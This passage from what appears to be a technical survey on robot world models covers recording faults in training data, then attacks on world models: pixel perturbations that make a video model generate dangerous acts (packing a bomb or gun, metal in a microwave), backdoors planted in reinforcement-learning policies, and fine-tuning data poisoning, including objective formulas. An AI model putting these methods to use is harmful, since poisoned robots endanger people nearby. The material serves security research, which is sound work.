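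They also trained the video generator on 9.7 hours of simulated collisions and other extreme events alongside 4.6 hours of real driving. Without the simulated clips, an automated judge's score for physical plausibility stayed at 0.71 on one set and fell only from 0.87 to 0.84 on the other. Human raters saw a larger difference on the second set, where 57% preferred the version trained with simulated clips and 15% the version without them, though the paper's text gives 53% and 13%. Both versions used the path corrector, which had already learned from simulated collisions, and this may be why the plausibility score hardly changed.

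Developers can also create this bias when they clean their data. For *MolmoAct2* (2026), a VLA, the developers filtered DROID, a large public collection of Franka recordings from many laboratories, down to 74,604 episodes, all marked as successful. That selection suits a policy that copies what it is shown, but a world model trained on it would have no failed episodes to learn from. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording whether the data are intact separately from whether the task succeeded, because an intact recording of a dropped cup is useful, unlike footage from a frozen camera. For the dataset *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), reviewers flag unintended contact and failed tasks in the same inspection as sensor faults, so a developer who discarded every flagged episode would lose evidence about collisions along with the faulty recordings.

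### What recording faults teach a world model

Other faults are mistakes in the records themselves. Researchers have documented several kinds in robot datasets, but the papers below did not measure how they affect a world model. The likely effects follow from the training loss, which treats the recorded next state as correct.

One such fault is a camera that lags behind the robot's other sensors. *FELT* (2026), which generates touch signals from video, reports a camera lag of 0.315 seconds, which the researchers corrected before training. An arm moving at 20 cm per second travels about 6 cm in that time. Without the correction, each image would show the arm about 6 cm behind its true position, and a planner could act as if the arm had not yet reached a cup it had already hit. Because the held-out recordings would have the same lag, the model's test error could look normal.

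A varying lag would instead make the same action appear with different outcomes, and a model trained on squared error would predict their average. *Learning From a Steady Hand* (2026), which studies a robot that works under a microscope, attributes most of the remaining calibration error on one of its two microscopes to mismatched timestamps.

Action labels can be wrong too. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that every demonstration in the original BridgeData V2 dataset began with an all-zero action. The VLA policy trained on this data often froze, and removing the first step of each demonstration mostly solved the problem. The same records can be harmless to a world model, because a zero action is correct if the arm was standing still. If it was moving, however, the model learns that the arm can move without a command.

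Combining datasets also introduces inconsistent formats. *ABot-M0* (2026), which presents another VLA, discarded recordings that had missing action values or did not specify how they represented rotation. If a developer guesses the representation wrongly, the model learns to associate a command with a turn that the command would not produce.

For a text-conditioned world model, a wrong instruction is equivalent to a wrong action. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives the example of a recording labelled "open the oven" in which the robot closes it. Both the video and the movements look normal, so such a recording can pass standard quality filters. The paper is about vision-language-action models (VLAs), but a world model trained on enough such mislabelled recordings could generate a video of the opposite task to the one in the instruction.

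Calibration records, which describe where a camera is and how it forms an image, can also be badly wrong. *CtRNet-X* (2024) used DROID's recorded camera positions to draw the outline of the robot over ten videos. The overlap with the robot in the image was 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.84 when the researchers re-estimated the positions. Ten videos are too few to show how common the fault is. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) reports only that DROID's positions are sometimes wrong, and *3DROID* (2026) found that four of its scenes had inherited all-zero camera parameters from DROID.

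Errors in these values can't affect a world model that uses only images and movements measured from the robot's base. The errors matter if a developer uses the values to convert movements into the camera's point of view. The training data could then pair a command to move left with a video of the arm moving forward.

In the Wall task from the planning experiments, correcting a recording fault in the stored positions roughly doubled the planner's success. But the task was a simple simulation with an error in every episode, so the size of the gain doesn't apply to a robot dataset in which only some recordings are faulty.

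### Training a policy and a world model in turn

If a developer trains a policy on imagined rollouts and then trains the world model on data from that policy, each could in principle make the other worse. *VLAW* is a test of such a loop on a real robot. In each round, Guo, Lee and colleagues did the following:

1. They ran the policy on the real robot 50 times for each type of task.
2. They fine-tuned the world model on these attempts, together with the original DROID data.
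3. They ran the policy inside the world model to generate 500 synthetic attempts per type of task.
4. A vision-language model judged which synthetic attempts had succeeded, and they fine-tuned the policy on those and on the real successes.

After two rounds, the success rate was 39.2 percentage points higher than the starting policy's. The synthetic attempts accounted for 11.6 points of the gain.

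The false successes described earlier could spread errors through step 4. Suppose the policy would fail in 50 of 100 real attempts, the judge correctly identifies what each video shows, and the error rates from the 50 clips apply. The world model trained only on expert demonstrations would show about 47 of the 50 real successes as successes, along with about 27 of the 50 failures. More than a third of the videos selected for training would then teach motions that fail. If the world model's training data included the robot's own attempts, the share would be about 5%.

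Real attempts also limit how far an error can spread. If the policy learns a motion that works only in the world model, it will probably fail on the real robot in the next round, and the recorded failure then helps correct the model. On the drawing task, the policy did worse when the researchers left real successes out of its training data.

Guo, Lee and colleagues did not test whether errors accumulate, and two rounds would be too few to show much about a slow build-up. They also never trained the world model on its own output, which would be riskier because a false prediction would enter the training data as a recorded next state. The model's prediction would already match that state, so the residual would be small and training would not correct the error.

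### How these faults differ from poisoning

An attacker can choose which action the model gets wrong and which object triggers the error, but accidental faults are untargeted. A badly calibrated camera affects every scene it records, and a coverage gap can affect any situation the operators didn't record. Whether the resulting error makes a dangerous action look attractive depends partly on chance, but a planner that searches many plans is more likely to find one that the model overrates.

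A test of average error can miss both kinds of fault, because errors in rare situations barely change the average. If no test recording contains a collision, errors about collisions don't change it at all. The choice of measure can also hide faults. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a generated path can lie close to real ones and still require more grip than a car's tyres have. It proposes counting how many generated paths respect physical limits like this one and comparing that count with the one for the training data.

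Coverage gaps can also make poisoning easier. In the earlier red sticker example, accurate recordings of pushes with the sticker on the table would have given the model evidence against the false outcome. More recordings without the sticker would improve the model's predictions for ordinary pushes but could leave the backdoor in place.

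## Safe demonstrations that yield dangerous synthetic videos

An attacker can exploit the gaps in a world model's training data. Rathbun and colleagues devised an attack on text-conditioned world models called visual prompt hijacking. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a harmless recording, and the world model then generates a video of a dangerous act even though the developer asked for a safe one. The attack worked far more often when the camera was in a slightly unfamiliar position. The researchers tested the attack in simulated scenes and did not train a robot policy on the videos.

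### What the data supplier can change

Suppose a developer buys a recording of an arm putting a toy train into a gift box while a bomb lies nearby. Nothing dangerous happens in it. The developer gives the recording's first frame to the world model with the instruction to pick up the train, and the model generates a video of the arm putting the bomb in the box.

Rathbun and colleagues let the attacker alter only the video frames, and the altered recordings must still be safe to train on directly. The attacker also cannot influence the instruction that the developer will write.

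The attack requires white-box access to the developer's world model, and the attacker may lack this even when the developer starts from a public model. A developer who follows the DreamGen procedure first fine-tunes the model, which produces weights that nobody else has. Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned a public model and attacked that fine-tuned version. Their results do not show whether images optimised against the public version would still work after a developer had fine-tuned it privately.

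The changes to each frame must also stay within a bound, measured in LAB space, a colour system with one scale for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. A pixel may change by up to 5 points in lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, and by up to 20 points on each colour scale, which runs from −128 to 127. The researchers describe the bound as a way to keep the changes imperceptible, but in their appendix they call the values relatively large and say they expect later attacks to need less. Twenty points is about 8% of a colour scale, and a tint of that size on a plain tabletop could well be visible. The reported success rates measure only what the world model generated, not whether a reviewer would have noticed the altered frames.

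### How pixels can override an instruction

The target was Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video world model from the chip maker NVIDIA. It generates video by removing noise step by step. According to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), the technical paper on the model, training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a real video $v$ in some proportion $\tau$:

$$v_\tau = (1-\tau)\,v + \tau\,\epsilon$$

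The network receives this mixture together with the instruction and, usually, the starting frames. It learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - v$, which points from the video towards the noise. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted velocity in small steps.

As a toy example, suppose a video is a single number, the gripper's final position. The train is at −1, the bomb is at +1, and generation starts from a random value of 0.2. Given the instruction to pick up the train, the network predicts a velocity of 0.2 − (−1) = 1.2, and subtracting this from 0.2 gives −1, the train's position. If the instruction were to pick up the bomb, the network would predict 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the same subtraction would give +1, the bomb's position.

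The network's velocity prediction also depends on the starting frames, so an attacker can change it by altering them. If the altered frames change the prediction from 1.2 to −0.8, the gripper ends up at the bomb even though the instruction still names the train. If they change it only halfway, to 0.2, the gripper stops at 0, between the two objects, and the video shows neither task.

The attacker therefore chooses a dangerous act that the robot could perform in the scene and writes an instruction $t^\star$ for it. Let $x$ be the original frames, $x'$ the altered ones and $t$ a safe instruction, and let $S$ stand for the model's internal response to frames and instruction together. The attack looks for the altered frames, within the colour bound, that make this distance as small as possible:

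$$D\big(S(x', t),\; S(x, t^\star)\big)$$

In the experiments, $S$ was the predicted velocity and $D$ was the mean squared difference. The attacker does not know which instruction the developer will use, so the attack averages the distance over a range of safe instructions. If the attack succeeds, the model processes the safe instruction with the altered frames much as it would process the dangerous instruction with the original frames.

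Rathbun and colleagues describe this goal in words, but their printed formula is looser. It has the altered frames on both sides of the comparison, so an image that stopped the instruction from affecting the model's output at all would also satisfy it.

### Why painting the words into the image is different

Cosmos-Predict2.5 processes images and instructions separately. A video autoencoder compresses the starting frames purely as pictures, while a language model encodes the instruction and passes it to the video network through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the video use information from the text. If an attacker wrote "put the bomb in the box" on the image, the model would process the words as shapes in the scene, not as an instruction. Some other AI models convert images and text into vectors in a shared space, where an attacker can alter an image until the model treats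 it like a chosen sentence. An attack on Cosmos-Predict2.5 instead has to change how the model responds to the instruction it already has.

This argument is sound for the instruction channel, but painted words could still have an effect. Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) found in *In-Video Instructions* that three other video models (Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Wan 2.2) could follow short commands and arrows drawn on the first frame. In one test, they gave each of three cars a different command and generated 24 videos. The car told to stop did so in 95.8% of them, compared with 58.3% when the commands came as ordinary text. The car told to reverse did so in only 20.8%, though ordinary text did even worse. Video networks can evidently learn what tends to happen after words appear in a picture.

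But Fang and colleagues also gave the models a text prompt, "Follow the instructions step by step", which a data supplier could not do. A painted command would have to compete with the developer's own instruction. It would also be visible in the recording, and drawn commands often stay visible in the generated video. This route of attack could become more direct, because the language model that encodes instructions for Cosmos-Predict2.5 can also accept images, though NVIDIA's developers left that feature for later work.

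### Nine dangerous objects

Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 on the LIBERO tasks and built three new scenes in the same simulator. In one, the arm packs toys into a gift box while a weapon lies within reach. In another, it places things on a stove, where oil or cardboard could catch fire. In the third, it puts food on a plate that will go into a microwave, so metal must stay off the plate.

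For each dangerous object, the researchers made five altered images and generated four videos from each image, using different random noise for each video. They watched the videos themselves and counted a video as a success if the arm's movements would have completed the dangerous act. Each cell of the table covers 20 videos, so one video accounts for 5 percentage points.

They repeated this with the camera either in the position used for the LIBERO recordings or very close to it. The instruction was either vague ("pick up the toy train") or specific ("pick up the blue and red toy train").

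| Scene and object | New angle, vague instruction | New angle, specific instruction | Familiar angle, vague instruction | Familiar angle, specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift box: bomb | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Gift box: dynamite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gift box: gun | 100% | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Stove: bottle of oil | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Stove: cardboard | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stove: cereal box | 90% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
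| Microwave: fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microwave: knife | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Microwave: cheese grater | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |

With unaltered images, the model never generated the dangerous act for eight of the nine objects. The exception was the gun, which the arm packed in 10% of videos from the new angle and 5% from the familiar one. The gun's 100% in the first column is therefore clear evidence of an attack, but its 10% in the last column is almost no evidence of one.

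The camera angle made the largest difference. Summed across objects and instruction types, 101 of 360 videos from the new angle were dangerous, compared with 26 of 360 from the familiar one. Dangerous videos were at least as common from the new angle for every object and type of instruction. With the cereal box and a vague instruction, moving the camera back to its familiar position cut the share of dangerous videos from 90% to 5%. The instruction had a smaller effect, but always in the same direction, with 78 dangerous videos for vague instructions and 49 for specific ones.

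Rathbun and colleagues conclude that a world model is easiest to manipulate when it is uncertain about the scene or the task. A likely reason is that several continuations of the video are then almost equally plausible, so a small shift in the model's response can determine which one it generates. A familiar view and a precise instruction leave few plausible continuations, so the altered pixels have to change the response much more.

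They also cite the gift-box scene, which was less like the training data than the two kitchen scenes and had the highest overall success rate. That evidence is weaker because the gun accounts for 51 of the 59 dangerous gift-box videos, and it was also the only object the model sometimes picked up without an attack. With only the bomb and the dynamite, the gift box would have had the lowest success rate of the three scenes.

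Results varied just as much between objects. The gun, the cereal box and the cheese grater accounted for 110 of the experiment's 127 dangerous videos, while the dynamite and the fork produced none. The researchers suggest that dynamite was too unfamiliar for the model to generate a robot handling it, and that the fork was too small. If so, the attacker needs an unfamiliar scene that contains a familiar object. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it doesn't obviously explain why results differed between the cereal box and the other cardboard.

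Each cell covers only 20 videos, which limits what it can show. Even if the videos were independent, a result of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of about 14%. They are not fully independent, because each group of four shares an altered image. A rate of 20% could mean that one image worked all four times or that four images each worked once. The first would be more useful to an attacker, who could then use that image alone. The comparison also lacks images with random noise of the same strength, so it can't separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of altering the image at all.

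A developer could try to resist the attack by writing specific instructions and using only familiar camera angles, but the data supplier decides where the camera stands and which objects are on the table, and an unusual angle would not look suspicious. Avoiding unfamiliar scenes would also make synthetic demonstrations much less useful, because they are meant to cover situations that the developer has not recorded.

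### Objects that change identity

In many of the successful attacks, the video showed the dangerous object turning into the one the instruction asked for. The cheese grater did this in nearly every successful case, becoming something safe, such as a steak, which the arm then reached for. In another video, a knife became a block of cheese just after the arm picked it up. Rathbun and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack changes how the model interprets the image and instruction together, because the steak would not be expected to appear if the attacker had simply overwritten the video.

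The change makes the danger hard to spot because a viewer sees an arm putting a steak on a plate, as instructed. But Cosmos-Predict2.5 copies the starting frames into the beginning of the generated video, so the clip opens on the recorded scene, where the object is a grater. A robot that repeated the arm's movements in that scene would put metal on a plate bound for the microwave. The researchers scored the videos by hand because an automatic judge could mistake such a video for a failed attack.

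The same change could also weaken the poison. Once the grater looks like a steak, the remaining frames show the arm reaching for a steak, which is correct behaviour for a VLA to copy. Only the frames before the change show the arm moving towards a grater, and there may be few of those. The knife video would probably be more harmful as training data, because the knife still looked like a knife throughout the arm's reach. The success rates count videos whose movements would be dangerous in the original scene, but a policy trained on those videos might learn much less, or something different.

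### From a dangerous video to a dangerous robot

Only a trained policy could settle this. Rathbun and colleagues planned to train one on the videos by following the DreamGen procedure, but could not produce a useful one. The videos looked convincing but showed the arm grasping things in impossible ways, or objects appearing from nowhere. The inverse dynamics model that was meant to supply the actions was accurate on LIBERO recordings, but its error grew sharply in the new scenes, even with the same general camera and robot setup. The researchers suspect that their choice of a single-camera world model largely caused these problems. They therefore describe the attack as a proof of concept, unlike their attack on action-conditioned models, which they carried through to a trained policy.

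These faults would also stop an honest developer from training a good VLA on such videos, so the threat depends on better world models, and it is unclear whether those will be easier or harder to hijack. If uncertainty about unfamiliar scenes is the weakness, a model trained on more varied data should resist the attack better. But more accurate videos and action labels would also pass a dangerous movement on to the policy more faithfully. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, have since attacked newer systems, including Cosmos 3, but those attacks target how a model represents a scene or predicts the result of an action, so they don't show whether better models are easier or harder to hijack through written instructions.

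Attacks that failed to produce the dangerous act often ruined the video anyway. In one case, a chicken breast appeared in the gripper. In another, the model replaced an unfamiliar white bowl with one common in the LIBERO data, and the arm picked it up but never got it to the plate. Sometimes the model generated an entirely new scene. A policy trained on many such clips would probably perform badly at the developer's task, but the developer would also be more likely to notice them than a clean-looking video of a steak.

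Shen and colleagues provide separate evidence that an attacker can spoil a video. Their BadWorld attack does not target a particular action, and it works without knowing which camera movements or commands the user will choose later. Slightly altered images still led to videos in which the scene's structure collapsed, its content drifted or the user's controls stopped working properly. This kind of sabotage requires less of the attacker than hijacking, which has to replace one coherent action with another.

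Poison can also spread through the synthetic data that language models generate. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of a language model's training data and measured how much of the text it later generated contained the poison. With ordinary attacks the share was about 1% or less, because the questions used to generate synthetic text rarely touched on the poisoned topic. Their method, VIA, hides the poison inside ordinary answers so that the model repeats it in reply to unrelated questions. This raised the share to over 70% in the strongest variants, though the better-disguised versions spread less. In visual prompt hijacking, the attacker leaves the generator untouched and instead supplies the starting image, which is part of the prompt. The attack therefore doesn't depend on what the developer happens to ask about, only on the developer picking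 that image.

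## Altered images that implant a backdoor through a simulated world

The attack on written instructions reached only the generated video, but Rathbun and colleagues carried another attack, visual transition hijacking, through to a trained policy. In this attack on action-conditioned world models, the attacker alters a starting image so that the model's predictions stay usable after a chosen target action but break down after others. A policy trained on those predictions learns to take the target action when it sees a trigger and otherwise behaves normally. The evidence for the complete attack comes mainly from one simple simulated navigation task.

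### Making the target action pay

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making actions that lead to high returns more likely. To plant a backdoor through this process, an attacker has to make the target action lead to a higher return than the alternatives whenever the trigger is visible. Earlier attackers needed deeper access to the training process to do this.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believe was the first training-time backdoor in deep reinforcement learning. Their attacker stamped a small patch on video-game frames and changed the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it didn't. A stronger version also replaced the agent's actions. Altering about 20,000 of 80 million training frames was enough to implant the backdoor.

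Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that fixed rewards like these can fail when the rewards that follow outweigh them. Their attacker breaks into the training machine, waits for each episode to end and calculates how much to change the rewards. The target action followed the trigger 100% of the time in six simulated environments, ranging from driving to stock trading.

Many robot simulators return only the next state, and the developer's code calculates the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents Daze, an attack that a simulator's publisher can carry out without seeing any rewards. If the trigger is visible and the agent does not take the target action, the simulator executes random actions for several steps. If the agent does take it, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger. Random actions work badly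 in almost any task, so the agent loses reward by ignoring the target action.

With the trigger in 1% of time steps, Daze policies took the target action in 92% to 99% of triggered states on three standard simulated control tasks. The backdoor also worked on two physical robots, one of which accelerated into a crossing and hit another robot.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Where the attacker has to be |
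|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards, plus actions in the stronger version | In control of the training service or environment |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards, after each episode | Inside the training machine |
| Daze | Observations, and which actions the simulator executes | Behind the simulator, as its developer |
| Visual transition hijacking | Images from which simulated episodes start | Among the data suppliers, with knowledge of the world model's weights |

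A data supplier normally has no influence over how a simulator works. When a world model replaces the simulator, the supplier's images become inputs to the network that calculates each transition. (The attackers whom Riaño and colleagues study tamper with the network's weights instead.)

### Why the damage has to depend on the action

Pushing the latent state of an altered image as far as possible from that of the original makes the world model's predictions diverge from what would really happen, because such latent states are out of distribution. Rathbun and colleagues call this prediction collapse. It does not implant a backdoor by itself, because no action is worth learning if every action leads to a useless prediction. The images in the BadWorld attack by Shen and colleagues have this limitation, since they ruin the rollout regardless of which controls the user chooses.

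Making the image resemble a different valid state doesn't help either. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* points out that this changes where training starts but not which action is best in any given state.

Visual transition hijacking therefore makes the collapse depend on the action. Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the altered one, which also shows the trigger. Let $E(x)$ be the latent state of the original image, $M(x,a)$ the latent state that the model predicts after action $a$, and $a^+$ the target action. Cosine similarity, written $\cos$, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In slightly simplified form, the attack makes this sum as small as possible:

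$$\cos\big(M(x',a),\,M(x,a)\big) + 1 - \cos\big(M(x',a^+),\,E(x)\big)$$

The attack averages the sum over many non-target actions $a$ and over small variations of the target action. Minimising the first cosine pushes the prediction after a non-target action away from the correct one. Maximising the second cosine pulls the prediction after the target action towards the original starting state.

Rathbun and colleagues describe the predictions after the target action as normal, but under the formula the model should return the starting scene without the trigger, much as the Daze simulator does, instead of predicting where the action would really lead. The policy then loses one step and can carry on with its task.

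DINO-WM, the world model used in the main test, attaches a vector for the action to the vector for each image patch and processes them together (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *DINO-WM*). *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* reports that altered pixels can therefore change how such a network represents the action internally. That paper uses this effect to make a model predict the result of a different action from the one it received. For example, given a command to stop, the model could predict the result of a command to speed up.

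### One training episode

Rathbun and colleagues trained their policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when it leads to a better return than expected. At each step, the policy received the latent states of the current scene and the goal. It earned a bonus for getting closer to the goal than it had been so far in the episode, and a larger one for arriving. (The printed reward formula takes a minimum where this description needs a maximum, but a broken prediction would cost the policy reward under either version.)

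In this invented example, the goal is 10 units away in latent space. Each unit of progress earns 1 point and reaching the goal earns 20.

1. An episode starts from an altered image with the trigger in view. The policy has no preference yet, so it tries actions more or less at random.
2. Suppose it moves towards the door, which is the right thing to do. The model returns a broken latent state 25 units from the goal. Every later prediction builds on that state, the policy never gets closer than 10 units, and the episode earns nothing.
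3. In another episode from the same image, the policy happens to try the target action, which is to move down and to the right. The model returns the ordinary starting state, still 10 units from the goal. That step earns nothing, but the model now works normally. The policy goes through the door and earns 10 points for progress and 20 for arriving.
4. PPO makes the target action more likely in the triggered scene and the move towards the door less likely.

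After enough of these episodes, the policy learns to take the target action. In episodes that start from clean images, the target action has no such advantage, so the policy learns the ordinary route. The reward code works correctly throughout, because it measures the distance to the goal from whatever state the model supplies. The attacker also has no action labels to change, since the policy chooses its own actions.

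The attacker needs the altered pixels only during training, to break the world model. The policy later runs without a world model, and the attacker can then put the trigger in front of the robot.

The policy also has to try something close to the target action before it can learn the backdoor behaviour. This happens often when an action consists of two numbers, as it does here, but would happen less often by chance on an arm with many joints.

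### The full test in DINO-WM

DINO-WM combines a frozen image encoder, pretrained on a large image collection, with a transition model that predicts the next latent state from recent states and actions. DINO-WM has no reward head. Zhou and colleagues built it for planning, but Rathbun and colleagues used it as a simulator for training policies.

Their task, Single Wall, resembles the two-room task in the planning experiments described earlier. They trained one set of policies on clean images and another with 5% of the starting states altered, using five random seeds for each set. They then ran the policies in the task's real simulator rather than in the world model.

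The researchers measured how often the policy's action was within 0.2 of the target action in every dimension when the trigger was visible, and the average cosine similarity between the two actions. Both figures were much higher for the poisoned policies than for the clean ones, though the paper gives the values only in a chart. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies performed as well as the clean ones. In the examples shown, the same poisoned policy reached its goal without the trigger and ran into the bottom right corner with it.

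This is direct evidence that altered images given to a world model can change what a policy does outside it. Rathbun and colleagues describe the attack as the first to backdoor a deep reinforcement-learning policy only by manipulating a world model's inputs. But the full test covers one task with two-dimensional movement. The researchers had difficulty training policies in DINO-WM on Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block. They also had no comparison group trained on images with the trigger and random pixel changes, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from optimising the pixels.

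The reward also suited the attack because it depended on distance in latent space, so a prediction that collapsed away from the goal lost reward. Another developer might judge success with a separate network, which could give a broken prediction any score. If the scores did not favour the target action, training would not teach the policy to take it.

### Prediction damage in a larger model

Rathbun and colleagues also attacked the action-conditioned version of Cosmos-Predict2.5, using real robot images from DROID, a dataset the model had been trained on. They generated 20 attacks and, for a range of actions, compared the video generated from each clean image with the video from its altered version.

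The two videos became steadily more similar as the action approached the target, both in their images and in the model's embedding space. In the example shown, a random action produced a noisy video with objects that did not belong in the scene, while the video's quality stayed high with the target action.

The researchers did not train a policy in this model. The test therefore shows that the damage can depend on the action even in a large model trained on real recordings, but it does not show that the difference is large enough for a policy to learn a habit from it. The images were also familiar to the model. Unfamiliar camera positions made the attack on written instructions much more effective, but Rathbun and colleagues did not compare familiar and unfamiliar positions here.

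### Why R2-Dreamer resisted the basic attack

The basic attack failed on R2-Dreamer, a variant of DreamerV3 without an image decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent state that combines a memory of earlier observations and actions with a component sampled at random from a learned distribution. During training, one network infers the random component from the memory and the current image. Another network, the dynamics predictor, predicts it from the memory alone, and the training loss penalises differences between the two networks' outputs. An imagined rollout has no new images, so it relies on the dynamics predictor, which has learned to produce states like those in the training data.

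When Rathbun and colleagues gave R2-Dreamer an image of pure noise, it still predicted a believable trajectory, but one unrelated to the image. Under the basic attack, a non-target action led to a different but valid state. This state was as likely to be better for the policy as worse, so the policy gained nothing on average from the target action.

The researchers then added a term to the attack that uses R2-Dreamer's critic, which estimates future rewards. The term lowers the critic's estimate after non-target actions and raises it after the target action. The model can then keep predicting plausible states, as long as non-target actions lead to bad ones. They trained new PPO policies inside the model at a poisoning rate of 25%, with a target action of zero in every dimension, and averaged the results over five runs. A lower action error means the policy's actions were closer to the target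 when the trigger was visible.

| Simulated task | Action error with the trigger, clean policy | Action error with the trigger, poisoned policy | Return in the real simulator, clean policy | Return in the real simulator, poisoned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swinging up a pole and balancing it) | 0.49 | 0.08 | 166 ± 86 | 256 ± 37 |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target) | 1.41 | 0.51 | 626 ± 12 | 629 ± 28 |

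The Reacher result is clear evidence of an effect, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two errors are far apart. But if the errors are on the same scale as in Single Wall, the average of 0.51 is well outside the 0.2 margin that counted as success there. For Cartpole, the paper gives the poisoned error as 0.08 ± 0.5. The 0.5 may be a misprint for 0.05, because an error cannot fall far below zero, but taken literally, the range includes the clean policy's error of 0.49. Cartpole returns also varied too widely to show whether the backdoor affected ordinary performance. Rathbun and colleagues call the 25% rate very high and present the experiment as an additional finding.

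The researchers think the difference in architecture probably explains R2-Dreamer's resistance. DINO-WM calculates the next latent state directly from the current one, so a strange input can produce a strange output. R2-Dreamer tends to return to states it has learned, which removes the simplest way to punish non-target actions. However, a white-box attacker can use R2-Dreamer's critic to identify which of those states are bad, whereas DINO-WM has no critic. The critic is a reliable guide only if the developer's reward, which the attacker does not control, resembles the one used to train the critic. The comparison cannot isolate the cause of the resistance, because the two models also have different encoders and the researchers tested them on different tasks and at different poisoning rates.

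R2-Dreamer is also vulnerable to other attacks. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* shows that altered images of the Reacher arm can shift the model's latent state towards that of a different scene, so that its predictions start from the wrong state. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran white-box attacks on R2-Dreamer and three related agents across 20 simulated tasks. Attacks on the agents' value estimates, latent states or predicted dynamics could do as much damage as attacks directly on their actions. These run-time attacks planted no backdoor, but they are a reason not to assume that Dreamer-style models are generally robust.

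## Altered transitions in fine-tuning data

Rathbun and colleagues attack a world model through the images it receives, without changing its weights. An attacker who cannot overwrite the model can still change its weights by tampering with its fine-tuning data. Hu, Sun and Zheng demonstrated this with SWAAP, which alters some of the recordings a developer uses to update a world model, so that the planner makes worse plans with the updated model. In the main experiment, SWAAP lowered the average return on all twelve simulated tasks, by between 4% and 25%. The attack reduces performance in general and does not make the robot take a dangerous action chosen by the attacker.

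### Updating a model with a robot's own recordings

A pretrained world model can learn about a heavier tool or a slippery floor from the recordings of deployed robots, but anyone who can edit those recordings can also influence the model. The SWAAP attacker alters only the recorded next states, and only in a limited share of the transitions.

Besides access to the logs, the attacker needs the model's weights, including those for its encoder and its estimates of future reward, because SWAAP is a white-box attack. The attacker must also be able to try out plans in the real environment, because the attack compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. In the experiments, a simulator served as the real environment. To attack a physical robot, the attacker would need a similar robot or an accurate simulation of it.

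Editing the data is also easier in the experiments than it would normally be. In the main tests, each next state is a latent vector of 512 numbers, and the attack changes those numbers directly. A robot's logs would usually hold camera images or joint readings, which the encoder turns into latent vectors during training. An attacker who can edit only the logs would have to find images or readings that the encoder maps to the chosen vector, and there may be none.

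### A harmful model close to the real dynamics

SWAAP begins by looking for a target model, which is the world model the attacker would like the victim to end up with. This model should predict real transitions almost correctly and still lead the planner to a bad plan. Hu and colleagues write the search as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\psi}\; J(P,\theta(\psi)) + \lambda\, L(P_\psi,P) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\psi) \in \arg\max_{\theta'} J(P_\psi,\theta')$$

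Here $P$ is the real dynamics, meaning how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions, and $P_\psi$ is the world model with weights $\psi$. A policy $\theta$ earns a return of $J(P,\theta)$ in reality, while the model predicts a return of $J(P_\psi,\theta)$. The victim picks the policy with the highest predicted return (right expression), and the attacker wants that policy to earn as little as possible in reality (left expression). $L$ measures how far the model's predictions are from real transitions, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping them close.

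In the earlier example with the cup, an accurate model gives the direct path a cost of 13 and the detour a cost of 6. An attacker could make the planner choose the direct path by raising the predicted cost of the detour above 13, but that requires a large change to the model. Widening the predicted gap to the person by 2 cm also works, because it removes the 10-point penalty and lowers the cost of the direct path to 3. The search would favour this much smaller change.

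Hu and colleagues adjust a model and a policy together. This avoids working out how the victim's best policy shifts with every small change to the model, which requires computationally intensive second derivatives. They change the policy to lower its real return, and change the model so that this policy's predicted return matches that of the best policy they can find in the model. The closeness term $L$ keeps the model near the real dynamics. If the search succeeds, the bad policy looks like the best one available in the model.

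### The transition-gradient theorem

To make a bad policy look good, the attacker has to know how its predicted return depends on the model's weights. The transition-gradient theorem gives the answer:

$$\nabla_\psi J(P_\psi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s'))\;\nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(s' \mid s,a)\,\big]$$

- $\nabla_\psi J(P_\psi,\theta)$ is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the policy's predicted return fastest.
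- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the steps of imagined rollouts in which the policy $\theta$ chooses the actions.
- $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')$ is the value of landing in the state $s'$. It adds the reward for this step to the discounted return that the policy can expect from $s'$ onwards.
- $\nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(s' \mid s,a)$ is the direction in which a change to the weights makes the model consider $s'$ more likely after action $a$ in state $s$.

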